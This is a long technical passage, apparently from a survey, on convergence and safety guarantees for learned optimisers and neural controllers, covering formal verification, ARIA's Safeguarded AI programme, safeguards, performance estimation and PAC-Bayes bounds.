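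Other recent work is on a similar scale. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) certifies controllers with two to four layers of eight neurons. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, handled a full ten-dimensional drone model with under ten minutes of training. They used a different certificate, which shows that nearby trajectories draw closer together. Their method checks 2ⁿ corner cases for n dimensions, or 1,024 for the drone. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) observes that researchers' choice of network depends heavily on what their verification method can handle.

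A learned optimiser such as Celo2 would be hard to verify, even though its update network has only a few hundred parameters or fewer. The state of the system includes every weight of the model that the optimiser trains, so for a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the verifier would have to handle at least 1.3 billion dimensions. It would also need a usable formula for the loss, because the loss determines the gradient that the optimiser receives at the next step.

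### What the proof takes for granted

Shi and colleagues assume that the equations governing the drone are known, so their theorem holds for a real drone only to the extent that those equations describe its motors, its battery and the wind. Sometimes the description is itself learned. One problem set in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a drone whose equations of motion have been replaced by a small network trained to imitate them. In another, a generative network produces the distorted images that a classifier has to recognise. A proof about either system covers only what the substitute network produces.

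A specification can also fail to express what people want, even when the program checks it correctly. One property that Katz and colleagues tested required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The program found counterexamples in 35 networks. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable.

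*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a general framework for such proofs, with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the drone example, these are the equations of flight, the requirement to settle into a hover, and the branch-and-bound program. The framework is attractive because an untrusted AI could supply both a design and its proof, and people would have to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification.

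The dispute over this framework is mainly about how far it extends beyond such examples. One objection is that chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to build a world model. Supporters answer that the known laws of physics account for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have well-tested models for each of their fields. These points can both be true, because nobody can calculate in practice how a bridge or a cell will behave starting from particle physics. Engineers instead use approximations suited to each task, take many of the numbers from experiments, and add safety margins for what they have left out. A proof based on such a model is valid only under the conditions where its approximations hold, which experiments have to establish.

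A second objection is that some properties are hard to specify. A programmer can state precisely that a program never writes outside its own memory, and can often prove it. It is much harder to state precisely that a program will never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's computer, because the statement would have to describe all the computers the program might reach. A similar statement about a synthetic piece of DNA would have to cover the ways it could indirectly harm a living body.

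The supporters' best reply is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems. Engineers can design critical software and hardware from the start so that a proof is feasible, and state which attacks it must withstand. This is convincing for an operating system or a cryptographic library. But this approach replaces the original aim, a guarantee about what a powerful AI does, with guarantees about particular things the AI might attack. An AI that acted through some other route would not violate any of them. The installed system may also differ from the verified one, since, as the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof concerns a description of the product and not the product itself.

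### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA, may be the largest practical test of these ideas. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains why the plan changed. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised machine-learning models to building verification tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

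The first area of application is cybersecurity, where formal proof has its strongest record. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Such verification has not become routine because the effort of proof has historically grown too quickly with the size of the system. ARIA expects AI to reduce that effort.

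The thesis is more cautious about learned controllers. It concedes that finding a closed-form proof that a network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and proposes neural certificates instead. An AI would do the hard part, finding the certificate, and a small, trusted program would check it. This plan is reasonable, but the programs that now check learned Lyapunov functions are often the same large verifiers that compete in VNN-COMP. The systems certified so far also have around ten dimensions, whereas a national grid has thousands of interacting parts.

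### What cheap proofs would change

AI systems can already do much of the searching. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems can also write verification software. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second at VNN-COMP 2026, where it solved 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties for wrong answers. Inventing a Lyapunov function or an efficient way to split a problem may soon take very little effort.

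Unless NP equals co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any formal system, so even a better search method could not find one. Engineers can try to avoid such cases by training networks to be easy to verify, as Shi and colleagues did, but this often makes the networks less capable. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value. The classifiers label about 57% of ordinary test images correctly, on a dataset where conventional classifiers exceed 90%, and the verifier could prove the required robustness for only about 35%. Some of the lost accuracy comes from requiring robustness, whether or not anyone proves it.

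Making proofs easier to find also does not supply the statements to be proved. As proof search improves, Ammann writes, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people have to examine these carefully. AI can help by drafting specifications and finding surprising consequences, like those the ACAS Xu counterexamples revealed. Someone still has to decide whether such a consequence is a fault in the system or in the specification.

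The world model is the greater obstacle for a learned optimiser. When the optimiser trains a language model, its world is the loss as a function of more than a billion weights, which can be measured only on batches of text. A prover could assume a property of this function, such as a limit on its curvature, and derive convergence, but it could not establish from the batches alone that the assumption holds everywhere the optimiser might go.

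## Guarantees obtained by restricting what is learned

Engineers can also build in a guarantee before training by letting the network control only part of the algorithm and designing the rest so that the algorithm converges whatever the network does. Most of the proofs assume that the function f is smooth, meaning here that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Many also assume that f is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every critical point of f is then a global minimum.

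### Safeguards

A safeguard pairs the learned rule with a classical method that has a convergence proof, and switches to the classical method whenever a learned step fails a test. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, designed one for convex problems. Write T(x) for the point that one classical step from x would reach. At a solution T(x) = x, so the distance |x − T(x)|, called the residual, shows how far x is from solving the problem. For gradient descent, it is the step size times the size of the gradient. The procedure is as follows:

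1. Compute the residual at the starting point and store it as a reference value r.
2. Let the network propose a point y.
3. If the residual at y is at most 0.99r, move to y. Otherwise discard y and take the classical step to T(x).
4. If the residual at the new point is at most 0.99r, lower r. One version sets r to the new residual, and another multiplies r by a fixed factor below 1. Then return to step 2.

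Any constant between 0 and 1 can replace 0.99. Some versions lower r slowly, so that a learned step can temporarily increase the residual. Heaton and colleagues wanted this flexibility because good learned optimisers do not improve at every step.

The proof that the method converges has two cases. If the program accepts only finitely many learned steps, it runs the classical method after the last one, and that method converges from any starting point. If it accepts infinitely many, the updates drive r to zero, and with it the residuals of the accepted points. The classical steps in between cannot raise the residual, because T never moves two points further apart. Since the theorem also assumes that the residual grows without bound far from the origin, the iterates approach the set of solutions. The proof doesn't depend on the network's formula, because the network only proposes steps.

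The rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.2xₜ + 0.0001, which gets stuck at 0.000125 when minimising x², illustrates the safeguard. Here the fallback is exact gradient descent, and r is set to the latest residual. Starting from 1, the program accepts nine learned steps. It rejects the tenth because that step would improve the residual by only 0.3%, and it uses gradient descent from then on, so the iterates converge to zero.

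Heaton and colleagues tested a learned method on sparse coding, the task for which LISTA was designed, using signals with about twice as many non-zero entries as the training signals. The method diverged without the safeguard but converged with it, and the safeguard intervened only at iterations 2, 7 and 12.

Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, proposed a simpler test based on the loss:

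1. From the current point x, compute the learned proposal y and the gradient descent step z.
2. Evaluate f at both points.
3. Move to y if f(y) is lower than f(z), and otherwise to z.

The chosen point is at least as low as z, so every step of the combined method lowers f by at least α(1 − αL/2)|∇f(x)|², the decrease guaranteed for a gradient step of size α. Suppose that f is also strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Then |∇f(x)|² is at least 2μ times the gap between f(x) and the minimum, so each step multiplies the gap by at most

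1 − 2αμ(1 − αL/2)

The published proof misplaces the factor 2μ, but this does not affect the conclusion. For f(x) = x² with α = 0.4, μ and L are both 2, and the formula gives 0.04, exactly what gradient descent achieves.

The paper also states that without convexity the method converges to a local minimum, but its argument shows only that the gradient shrinks to zero if f has a lower bound. The iterates could keep moving, because the test does not limit the length of a learned step.

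The test also requires exact values of f, which take a lot of computation when f is an average over a large dataset. Vítků and colleagues instead let each method take ten steps, then compared the average losses on ten fresh batches. They waited ten steps because their learned optimiser raised the loss at first, and rejecting those early steps would have stopped it from working. On the task it was trained for, the unguarded optimiser started to diverge after about 1,000 steps, while the guarded version kept improving. On another dataset, the guarded version started to diverge after 20,000 steps. The researchers suspected that the difference between the two losses had become smaller than the noise in measuring them, and using more batches stopped the divergence.

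### Rules that converge for every setting of the weights

Martin and Furieri avoid switching altogether. They add a learned term v to gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α∇f(xₜ) + vₜ

The step size α must be between 0 and 1/L, and the squared lengths |vₜ|² must have a finite sum. The squared gradients then also have a finite sum for every smooth function with a lower bound, convex or not, so the gradient shrinks to zero. Each step lowers f by at least a multiple of |∇f(xₜ)|² minus a multiple of |vₜ|², and the v terms can raise f by only a finite total. An error of 0.0001 × 0.9ᵗ satisfies the condition, but a constant error of 0.0001 does not.

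Martin and Furieri enforce the condition by using one network to set the length of v and another to set its direction. The first network is designed so that its output decays to zero for any choice of weights, and the second is unrestricted. Training can therefore adjust all the weights freely, and the rule converges even if training stops early.

This form is also complete, in the sense that it can reproduce any algorithm whose steps and gradients both have finite sums of squares. Setting vₜ to the algorithm's step plus α∇f(xₜ) cancels the gradient terms and leaves the original step. The required vₜ can depend on the function being minimised. For example, imitating gradient descent with half the step size requires vₜ = ½α∇f(xₜ). The theorem does not show that a network of practical size can compute the required vₜ, or that training will find it.

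The result says nothing about speed. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, extended the approach to linear convergence. An algorithm converges linearly at rate γ, a number below 1, if its distance from the set of solutions after t steps is at most p(t)γᵗ times the initial distance, where p is a polynomial. The construction starts from a baseline algorithm that multiplies the distance by at most γ at every step, and adds a learned term whose length is at most some polynomial times γᵗ. The theorem has two parts:

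- Every such addition preserves linear convergence at rate γ, although the polynomial may have a higher degree.
- Every "regular" algorithm that converges linearly at rate γ to the same set of solutions equals the baseline plus some such term.

For the first part, let dₜ be the distance from the solutions at step t. Then dₜ₊₁ ≤ γdₜ + |vₜ|, and if |vₜ| is at most cγᵗ, repeating this inequality gives dₜ ≤ γᵗ(d₀ + ct/γ). The second part again defines v as the difference between the two algorithms. It requires the baseline to be Lipschitz continuous, so nearby points stay fairly close after a step. "Regular" means the algorithm's steps also shrink at rate γ, which excludes algorithms that reach the set of solutions and then jump around inside it forever.

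Gradient descent can serve as the baseline if the component of the negative gradient, −∇f(x), towards the nearest minimum is always at least μ times the distance to that minimum. Some non-convex functions meet this condition. The guaranteed rate, √(1 − μ²/L²), can be very slow. If L is 100 times μ, the rate is 0.99995, and guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in distance takes about 46,000 steps. The theorem only partly covers Nesterov's method, a faster classical algorithm that carries momentum from earlier steps, because it does not get closer to the solution at every step. For this method, the learned term can act only once every several steps, the guaranteed rate is slightly worse, and there is no completeness result.

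The restriction still allows unusual behaviour. When Martin and colleagues trained an addition to Nesterov's method for solving linear equations, it learned to start by moving uphill, which built up momentum sooner.

### Computing the worst case during training

Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, restrict learning much further. For gradient descent they learn two numbers per iteration, a step size αₖ and a momentum value βₖ:

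yₖ₊₁ = xₖ − αₖ∇f(xₖ)
xₖ₊₁ = yₖ₊₁ + βₖ(yₖ₊₁ − yₖ)

A rule this simple allows a computer to calculate its worst case, using a technique called performance estimation. Consider all convex functions with a given L, and all starting points within distance 1 of a minimum. The problem is to find the combination that makes f(x_K) − f* as large as possible after K steps, where f* is the minimum value. If the largest possible value is W, then for every function in the class and every starting point,

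f(x_K) − f* ≤ W|x₀ − x*|²

where x* is a point at which f reaches its minimum.

A computer cannot search through all convex functions, but the algorithm meets f at only finitely many points. The unknowns can therefore be the values fᵢ and gradients gᵢ at those points and at the minimum. Some function in the class fits these numbers exactly when every pair of points satisfies

fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + gⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) + |gᵢ − gⱼ|²/(2L)

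These conditions involve the vectors only through their inner products, so the program can search over a table of inner products instead. This makes it a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Its size grows with the number of steps but not with the number of variables in f, so it avoids the dimension limits that constrain neural network verifiers.

For a single gradient step with L = 1 and step size α, W is the larger of ½(1 − α)² and 1/(4α + 2). The function ½x² attains the first value, and a function that is a parabola near its minimum and continues as straight lines attains the second. A step size of 1 gives W = 1/6, and 1.5 gives the lowest possible value, 1/8. A step size of 3 gives W = 2, because the iterate overshoots the minimum of ½x² and lands twice as far from it as it started.

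Sambharya and colleagues choose a target for W and add a penalty to the training loss whenever W exceeds it. Each training update solves one semidefinite program and differentiates through the solution. After training, they freeze the step sizes and calculate W for them, so the guarantee holds however well training went.

They trained on only ten problems in each experiment and tested on 1,000 others. The table gives the mean number of iterations needed to reach an error of 0.0001 (0.001 for the drone), with W in brackets. The classical method is the OSQP solver for the drone and Nesterov's method for the other problems. W measures different kinds of error in different experiments, so its values can be compared only within a row.

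| Problem | Classical method | Learned, W ignored | Learned, W limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, loose limit | 484 (0.011) | 31 (infinite) | 39 (0.772) |
| Logistic regression, tight limit | 484 (0.011) | 31 (infinite) | 101 (0.219) |
| Sparse coding | 60 (0.010) | 22 (infinite) | 29 (0.100) |
| Non-negative least squares | 45 (3.06) | 18 (infinite) | 36 (0.692) |
| Drone control | 3,532 (0.071) | 26 (2.15) | 19 (0.099) |

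The drone comparison makes the learned methods look somewhat better than they are, because the classical solver needed only 1,560 iterations when it started from the solution to the previous problem.

An infinite W also caused problems in practice. When the researchers tripled the variance of the signals in sparse coding, the method trained with an infinite W ended with an error at least eight orders of magnitude larger than at the start. The method with a finite W had one sixth the error of Nesterov's method after 30 iterations. In sparse coding, its guarantee covers every possible signal because L depends only on a fixed matrix. In logistic regression, L depends on the data. The researchers used the largest L among the training problems, so the guarantee does not cover a new problem with a larger L.

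### Between the average and the worst case

Ranjan, Park and Stellato (2026), in *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization*, developed an adjustable compromise between ordinary training, which considers only the problems in the sample, and worst-case training, which protects against problems that may never arise. They record each training run as the table of inner products and function values used in performance estimation. An imagined adversary can alter these tables, provided that the average change is at most ε and each altered table still fits some function in the class. They train the step sizes to minimize the average loss after the most harmful alteration. This amounts to ordinary training when ε is close to zero and becomes worst-case design when ε is large.

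Ranjan and colleagues prove that for a suitable ε, the true average loss is, with high probability, no higher than the one calculated against the adversary. But the theorem's ε shrinks very slowly with the number of training problems N, roughly as N^(−1/q), where q is the number of distinct entries in a record. For ten iterations q is 89, so halving ε would take about 2⁸⁹ times as many problems. In the experiments, the researchers instead chose ε based on performance on held-out data, so the theorem does not directly cover the step sizes they tested.

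Those step sizes still performed well. On logistic regression problems like those in training, ordinary learning solved the most problems, followed by the robust method and then worst-case design. After the researchers rescaled the data, which increased L, the ordinary method's average loss no longer improved with more iterations. The robust method solved every problem to a tolerance of 0.001 and the most problems to a tolerance of 0.0001.

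### What the restrictions cost

Sucker and Ochs object that restrictions like these pull performance back towards that of hand-made algorithms. Measurements partly support this objection, most clearly for safeguards. In the sparse coding experiment, Sambharya and colleagues also tested a method with learned step sizes but no momentum. It needed 36 iterations without a safeguard and 50 with one, compared with 60 for Nesterov's method, so the safeguard removed more than half of the saving. At a looser tolerance of 0.001, the safeguard added only one iteration, 29 instead of 28. Safeguards probably slow the method because they judge steps individually or over a short stretch, while learned schedules sometimes include very large steps that do harm on their own but speed up the run as a whole. Performance estimation allows such steps because it evaluates the entire sequence.

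Limiting W also increased the number of iterations in every experiment except drone control, and the tighter limit increased it more. Even so, the slowest certified method for logistic regression took about a fifth as many iterations as Nesterov's. Some of this speed came from accepting a weaker guarantee, with W 20 to 70 times higher than for Nesterov's method. In non-negative least squares, however, the certified method was faster than Nesterov's and better in the worst case, so speed does not always require a weaker guarantee.

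Restriction can improve performance, because a rule with fewer adjustable numbers needs less training data. In the sparse coding experiment, LISTA had 7.5 million weights and needed 54 iterations after training on 10,000 problems, while the certified method needed 29 after training on ten problems. Martin and Furieri found a similar benefit when training a small digit classifier. After 20 steps, the classifier reached 87.0% accuracy with their convergent rule, 82.2% with an unrestricted network and 79.7% with the best hand-written method. The unrestricted network did slightly better on a variant of the classifier with ReLUs (88.3% against 86.3%), but it made the classifier's weights diverge in longer runs.

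### Which problems the proofs cover

These results come mostly from convex problems and small networks, and the proofs do not extend much further. Heaton and colleagues' guarantee requires convexity. Performance estimation, as used here, requires a convex function with a known L, a fixed number of steps, and a rule that combines past gradients using fixed coefficients. That excludes a rule like Celo2, in which a network computes each step. Martin and Furieri's theorem covers the most functions because it does not require convexity, but it guarantees only that the gradient shrinks to zero. Choosing α also requires an upper bound on L.

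Neural network training often has no such limit. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂, and is trained to output 1 when the input is 1. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², and its curvature in the w₁ direction is 2w₂², which grows without bound as w₂ grows, so no single step size is below 1/L everywhere. Engineers could confine the weights to a bounded region and calculate L there, but L could be so large that the permitted steps would be impractically small. A loss-based safeguard would still ensure that each step does at least as well as a gradient step from the same point, if it measures the loss exactly. But without a limit on L, gradient descent has no convergence guarantee, so this safeguard does not guarantee that the learned rule converges.

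## Convergence bounds derived from observed training runs

Engineers can also leave the network unrestricted and treat its runs as evidence. Sucker and Ochs proved a theorem that uses observed runs to derive a lower bound on the share of new problems on which the optimiser converges. It does not guarantee convergence on every problem.

### From passing runs to converging runs

The argument has four steps:

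1. Call a run that satisfies the three conditions of Attouch and colleagues (sufficient decrease, relative error and boundedness) a passing run. On a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz function, every passing run converges to a critical point.
2. On a randomly drawn problem, convergence is therefore at least as probable as passing.
3. The researchers run the optimiser on a sample of problems and count the runs that do not pass.
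4. A statistical theorem called a PAC-Bayes bound converts this count into an upper limit on the failure rate for new problems. The optimiser converges on at least the remaining share.

A classical proof has to show that the conditions for convergence hold for every problem in a class, whereas Sucker and Ochs only need them to hold often, and they measure how often by observing runs. They rely on these conditions because nobody can observe convergence directly. They also had to prove that the set of converging runs is regular enough to have a probability, which takes up much of the paper's appendix.

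### The bound

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to an optimiser whose weights are drawn at random, and it compares two probability distributions over those weights. The prior must not depend on the sample of problems, while the posterior may depend on it in any way and normally favours weights that did well. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, in which the error rate on new cases is at most the observed rate plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the two distributions.

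In the theorem of Sucker and Ochs, the penalised failure rate is

p = R + (D + log(1/ε))/λ

and the share of new problems on which the optimiser fails to converge is at most

(1 − e^(−λp/N)) / (1 − e^(−λ/N))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of sample problems. They must be independent draws from the distribution that will supply the new problems.
- R is the observed failure rate, which is the share of the N problems on which the run does not pass, averaged over weights drawn from the posterior.
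- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. For each set of weights, take the logarithm of its posterior probability divided by its prior probability, then average over the posterior. D is zero if the two distributions are the same.
- ε is the permitted chance that the sample was so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong.
- λ is a positive number that the researchers choose in advance.

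The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the researchers can choose one after studying the results. If λ is small compared with N, the limit is close to p itself. (The paper also prints a simplified inequality, which adds the penalty to the convergence rate where it should subtract it.)

Suppose N = 250, R = 5%, D = 5, ε = 0.05 and λ = 100. Since log 20 is about 3, p is 0.05 + 8/100 = 0.13. The numerator is then 1 − e^(−0.052), or 0.051, and the denominator is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.330. The optimiser fails on at most 15.4% of new problems and converges on at least 84.6%. If D were zero, it would fail on at most 9.5%.

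The limit depends heavily on λ. With the other numbers unchanged, λ = 10 gives a limit of 85%, λ = 250 gives 12.5% and λ = 2,000 gives 35%. The theorem covers one value at a time, so researchers who try several and keep the best result must add a penalty.

### The price of learning from the same data

The difference between 15.4% and 9.5% comes from using the same problems both to choose the optimiser and to judge it. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 148 candidate optimisers and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them. Then D = log 148 ≈ 5.

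Suppose that each of these candidates would fail on 10% of all problems. On a sample of 250, each would fail 25 times on average, but some would fail less often by chance. If the candidates' failures are unrelated, the candidate with the fewest will typically fail about 13 times, or 5.2%. Engineers who choose that candidate and ignore the selection (D = 0) would calculate a limit of 9.8%, which is below the true rate. With D = 5, they would calculate a limit of 15.6%, which is correctly above it.

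The proof of the general bound shows why D measures this penalty. For any weights h, let g(h) be a constant κ times the amount by which h performs better on the sample than in general.

1. The prior does not depend on the sample, so it is possible to calculate a limit C on the average of e^g over all samples and all weights drawn from the prior.
2. A positive quantity with a small average can't often be large. For at least a share 1 − ε of samples, the prior average of e^g is therefore at most C/ε.
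3. For every posterior, the posterior average of g is at most D plus the logarithm of the prior average of e^g.

Together these steps show that the posterior average of g is at most D + log C + log(1/ε). Dividing by κ gives the largest amount by which the observed failure rate can fall below the true rate. Sucker and Ochs used a version of this bound by Olivier Catoni that suits yes-or-no outcomes.

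Researchers can keep D small by using separate data to construct the prior. Sucker and Ochs used 500 problems to construct the prior, another 500 to monitor how often runs passed during training, and only 250 for the final bound. The optimiser trained for at least 150,000 iterations, but most of the learning happened on problems that the bound does not count. The formal evidence comes from the 250 problems, which were used only to choose among finished candidates.

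An ordinary held-out test keeps the test problems entirely separate from those used to train and select the system, so its bound needs no penalty for selection. This is usually the better choice when a computer can easily generate new problems. A PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when problems are scarce and engineers need to use each one for both training and evaluation.

### The two experiments

Sucker and Ochs tested their theorem on two kinds of problem.

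| | Quadratic functions | Training a small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 200 variables | 351 weights |
| What varies between problems | Curvature and position of the minimum | The data to fit: 50 noisy points from a random polynomial |
| Hand-written baseline | Heavy-ball method, set for the best worst-case rate | Adam, with the best of 100 step sizes |
| Iteration limit in training | 500 | 250 |
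| Guaranteed share of new problems | About 75% | About 92% |

Ordinary training did not produce a useful guarantee. It rewarded the optimiser for making the loss after each step small relative to the loss before it, which made the optimiser fast, but its runs seldom satisfied sufficient decrease throughout. The researchers then continued training in blocks of 1,000 iterations, keeping a new version only if more of its runs met this condition, until about 90% did. They describe this stage as difficult and time-consuming, and it may not succeed.

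This stage also weakens the claim that the method leaves the optimiser unrestricted. The network can propose any step, but the selection favours versions that lower the loss every time. Heaton and colleagues designed their safeguard so that the loss would not have to fall every time.

On the quadratic functions, the learned optimiser approached the minimum much faster than the heavy-ball method, a form of gradient descent with momentum. The test problems favoured the learned optimiser because they all shared a simple structure that a network could learn in training. The heavy-ball method's settings had to suit every quadratic function within the same range of curvatures, but the method is proven to converge on all of them, not just 75%.

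The bound was close to the share of passing runs that the researchers measured on new problems. However, considerably more runs converged than passed, with convergence defined as a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Some runs evidently reached the minimum even though their loss had risen along the way, so the bound understated how often runs converged.

The learned optimiser lowered the small network's training loss faster than Adam, a widely used hand-written method. The researchers could not measure how often it converged, because they did not know where the critical points were. They instead continued each run with 50,000 steps of gradient descent at a step size of one millionth and treated the end point as critical. This check is weak because, in a direction with curvature c, those steps multiply the gradient by about e^(−0.05c), a reduction of only 5% if c is 1. The figure of 92% therefore depends on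 both the theorem and how well the researchers could check its conditions.

### What a few hundred steps establish

A run that passes for 500 steps may violate a condition at step 501, so the observed failure rate can be too low and the guarantee too optimistic. Runs that converge without passing have the opposite effect. Nobody knows which error is larger on a new class of problems.

Fitting the constant B after the run made the relative-error check empty in the quadratic experiment, and the sufficient-decrease check has a similar weakness. If its constant A can also be chosen afterwards, every run in which the loss falls at each step will pass, because A can be set to the smallest ratio of decrease to squared step length in that run.

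With constants chosen this way, the quadratic experiment supports only the conclusion that the loss falls at each of the first 500 steps on about 75% of new problems. This guarantee is valid because a PAC-Bayes bound applies to any property of a run. But it doesn't establish convergence, since the rule with the small constant error can also lower the loss at every step, and that rule never reaches a critical point.

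Fixing A and B in advance would make the check more informative. If the conditions hold for T steps and f is never negative, the squared step lengths add up to at most f(x₀)/A, so the shortest step is at most √(f(x₀)/(AT)). The gradient after that step is at most B times the step's length. With f(x₀) = 1, A = 1.5, B = 4.5 and T = 500, the run must have reached a point with a gradient of about 0.16 or less. This conclusion does not depend on what happens after step 500, but it is modest, and the engineers could have measured the gradient directly.

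Sucker and Ochs do not rely on the gradient alone because it can be small far from any critical point, as it is for e⁻ˣ when x is large. For |x| it is also uninformative, because its size is 1 everywhere except at the minimum. They argue that with enough iterations, their conditions ensure the optimiser gets close to a critical point. That is true if the conditions continue to hold, but constants fitted after the run do not indicate how many iterations are enough.

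### Guaranteeing a tolerance instead of convergence

Sambharya and Stellato avoid these difficulties because their guarantee concerns whether the error is below a chosen tolerance after k steps, which a finite run can determine. The guarantee does not cover later steps, but it is often more useful for a program that has to return an answer within a fixed time.

For learned optimisers, the guarantee comes from a PAC-Bayes bound in which both the prior and the posterior are normal distributions over the weights. After training, up to 20,000 sets of weights are drawn from the posterior and each is run on all 50,000 training problems, for a total of up to a billion short runs. One further bound then accounts for the limited number of weight draws, and another for the limited number of problems.

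D depends heavily on the number of weights. If the two distributions are equally wide, a weight whose average moves by u standard deviations during training adds u²/2 to D. If every weight moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, D is 0.25 for 50 weights and about 19,700 for 3.9 million. With 3.9 million weights, the limit on the failure rate would be about 33% even if no run failed on any of the 50,000 problems.

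Their results for recovering a signal from noisy measurements in ten steps show the effect. The table gives the error that each method stayed within on 90% of problems, in decibels relative to the signal. Lower is better, and 0 means the error is as large as the signal.

| Method | Learned weights | Measured error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALISTA | 20 | −29.8 | −27 |
| GLISTA | 50 | −39.2 | −38 |
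| TiLISTA | 131,092 | −28.6 | −22 |
| LISTA | 3.9 million | −1.0 | 0 |

ALISTA and GLISTA calculate their large matrix in advance instead of learning it, and TiLISTA learns one matrix and uses it at every step. The guarantees for these three methods are far better than the measured result for FISTA, which was −1.6. The guarantee for LISTA is worthless because a program that always outputs zero would meet it.

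Sambharya and Stellato trained the optimisers to minimise the bound. At first this often pushed the weights back towards the centre of the prior, because the easiest way to lower the bound was to learn almost nothing. They solved this by holding the penalty for moving away from the prior near a target value chosen by cross-validation.

In another experiment, the program learned initial weights for a small network that had to fit a sine curve from five points. After ten gradient steps, the fitted curve was guaranteed to stay within 1 unit of the true one on 81% of new curves. For a network whose ordinary training did not include these steps, the figure was about 33%. But the upper limit on the failure rate never fell below 5%, so the researchers could not guarantee any distance for 95% of curves.

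Combining observed runs with a classical proof can remove this floor. In one design by Sambharya and Stellato, a network predicts only the starting point, and a classical method takes over from there. Assuming that the problem data and solutions are bounded, they prove a limit, with a small permitted chance of error, on how far the predicted start can be from a solution. The classical convergence rate guarantees success from any start within that distance after enough steps, so the limit on the failure rate can fall to zero.

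They tested this design on quadratic functions of 20 variables, with gradient descent as the classical method. To reach a tolerance of 0.01 on 90% of problems, gradient descent needed 304 steps when started from zero and 264 when started from the solution of the most similar known problem. With the learned start, one step was enough in the tests, and the PAC-Bayes guarantee was 158 steps.

*Deep FlexQP*, a learned solver for constrained quadratic problems, has a PAC-Bayes guarantee for its average performance. It measures errors on a logarithmic scale, which distinguishes better between very small errors and gives a much tighter bound. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a few results can still be very poor if most are good.

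### A random draw or a fixed optimiser

Ranjan and colleagues raise two objections to closely related papers by the same research groups, and both apply to the guarantees here too. One is that a PAC-Bayes bound can describe a different optimiser from the one in use. The bound covers weights drawn afresh from the posterior for each problem, whereas engineers normally deploy one fixed set. Sucker and Ochs, for example, calculate a posterior over a finite set of candidates and then, for simplicity, use only the most probable one.

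That candidate could fail more often than the average. For example, if it has half of the posterior probability and the average failure rate is at most 25%, its failure rate could be as high as 50% if the other candidates never fail.

The theorem holds for every posterior, so the researchers can bound the chosen candidate alone by using a posterior that puts all its weight on it. D is then log(1/p), where p is the candidate's prior probability. The example with 148 candidates already works this way, so its limit of 15.6% applies to a single fixed optimiser.

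The remedy fails for the normal distributions that Sambharya and Stellato use, because any single set of weights has prior probability zero, which makes D infinite. Ranjan and colleagues mention an earlier bound for learned starting points that covers fixed weights, but it adds a margin for the worst small disturbance of the starting point. A held-out test of the fixed optimiser avoids the problem.

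### Problems from a different source

The more fundamental objection of Ranjan and colleagues is distribution shift, which limits held-out tests as well as these bounds.

The independence assumption can also fail. In control, a program solves a sequence of problems, each dependent on the last, and Sambharya and Stellato acknowledge that their bounds do not cover this case. Zitouni and colleagues have extended PAC-Bayes bounds to some dependent data. They study programs that learn by acting in a simulated environment, where each state depends on the one before. The penalty in their bound includes the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. Their result allows dependence within an episode but not between episodes.

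A change of distribution is harder to deal with. If engineers know that at most 10% of new problems will come from an unfamiliar source, they can assume the optimiser fails on all of those, which raises a 15.4% limit on the failure rate to 0.9 × 15.4% + 10%, or about 24%. But if every problem changes slightly, for instance because a sensor now reports larger numbers, this calculation treats all of them as unfamiliar and gives a limit of 100%. A useful limit would require knowing how the optimiser responds to such changes, which can't be learned from a count of past successes.

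Ranjan and colleagues trained a schedule of step sizes for ISTA to recover signals from noisy measurements, then tested it on signals with a larger variance. The algorithm still solved many of the problems, but its average performance became much worse. The researchers infer that it diverged on a few of them.

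## How much confidence a failure-free record can support

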